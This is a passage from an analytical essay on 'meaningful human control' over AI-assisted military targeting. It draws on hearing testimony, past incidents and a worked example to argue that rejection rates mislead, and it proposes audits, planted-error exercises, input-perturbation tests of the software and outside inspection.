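Many governments and the Red Cross want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Jungherr and colleagues summarise this as requiring a person to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and be accountable for the result. Critics can object, as they do to "appropriate" judgement, that two governments can endorse the phrase and mean quite different things by it. More human control also isn't always safer. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, rejected a correct reading and shot down an airliner.

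Witnesses at the September hearing suggested more concrete tests. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that fast targeting makes it hard to determine whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Chapa wanted to know whether investigators can audit a decision afterwards.

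A military could pass any one of these tests and still make terrible mistakes. The planners at Minab had years to check a building. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had some information, but their friend-or-foe query depended on the same missing signal that had caused the software's error. Israeli officers had the formal power to reject Lavender's suggestions, but their superiors pressed them for more targets.

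The power to refuse is particularly easy to measure badly. Suppose that software recommends 1,000 targets at each of two headquarters, that 50 are wrong in each case, and that officers at both reject 50. At the first headquarters, 40 of the rejected targets are wrong ones, so 10 bad targets remain. At the second, tired officers reject targets at random:

50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5 wrong targets rejected, on average

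About 47 bad targets remain, although both headquarters can report that their officers refused 5% of the recommendations. Planting 20 mistakes in an exercise would show the difference between the two, because the first headquarters should catch about 16 and the second about one.

An average review time can hide many reviews of a few seconds, so auditors would need the time spent on each target, the images the officer opened and the dates of those images. They should also look for cases in which a superior overruled an officer's objection, because an officer who learns that objecting achieves nothing will eventually stop.

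Auditing the software is harder because, as Chapa warned, it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. Auditors can still change one detail that should not affect the result, such as the order of the reports, and run the software again. If a house moves from the bottom of the target list to the top, the recommendation was too unstable to justify an attack.

Somebody outside the headquarters must be able to see the results. The Senate draft would require records of how systems select targets, but a commander who approved a thousand strikes is a poor judge of whether the approvals were careful. An inspector general or a congressional committee with access to secret records could compare several headquarters and investigate any whose officers almost never found a mistake.
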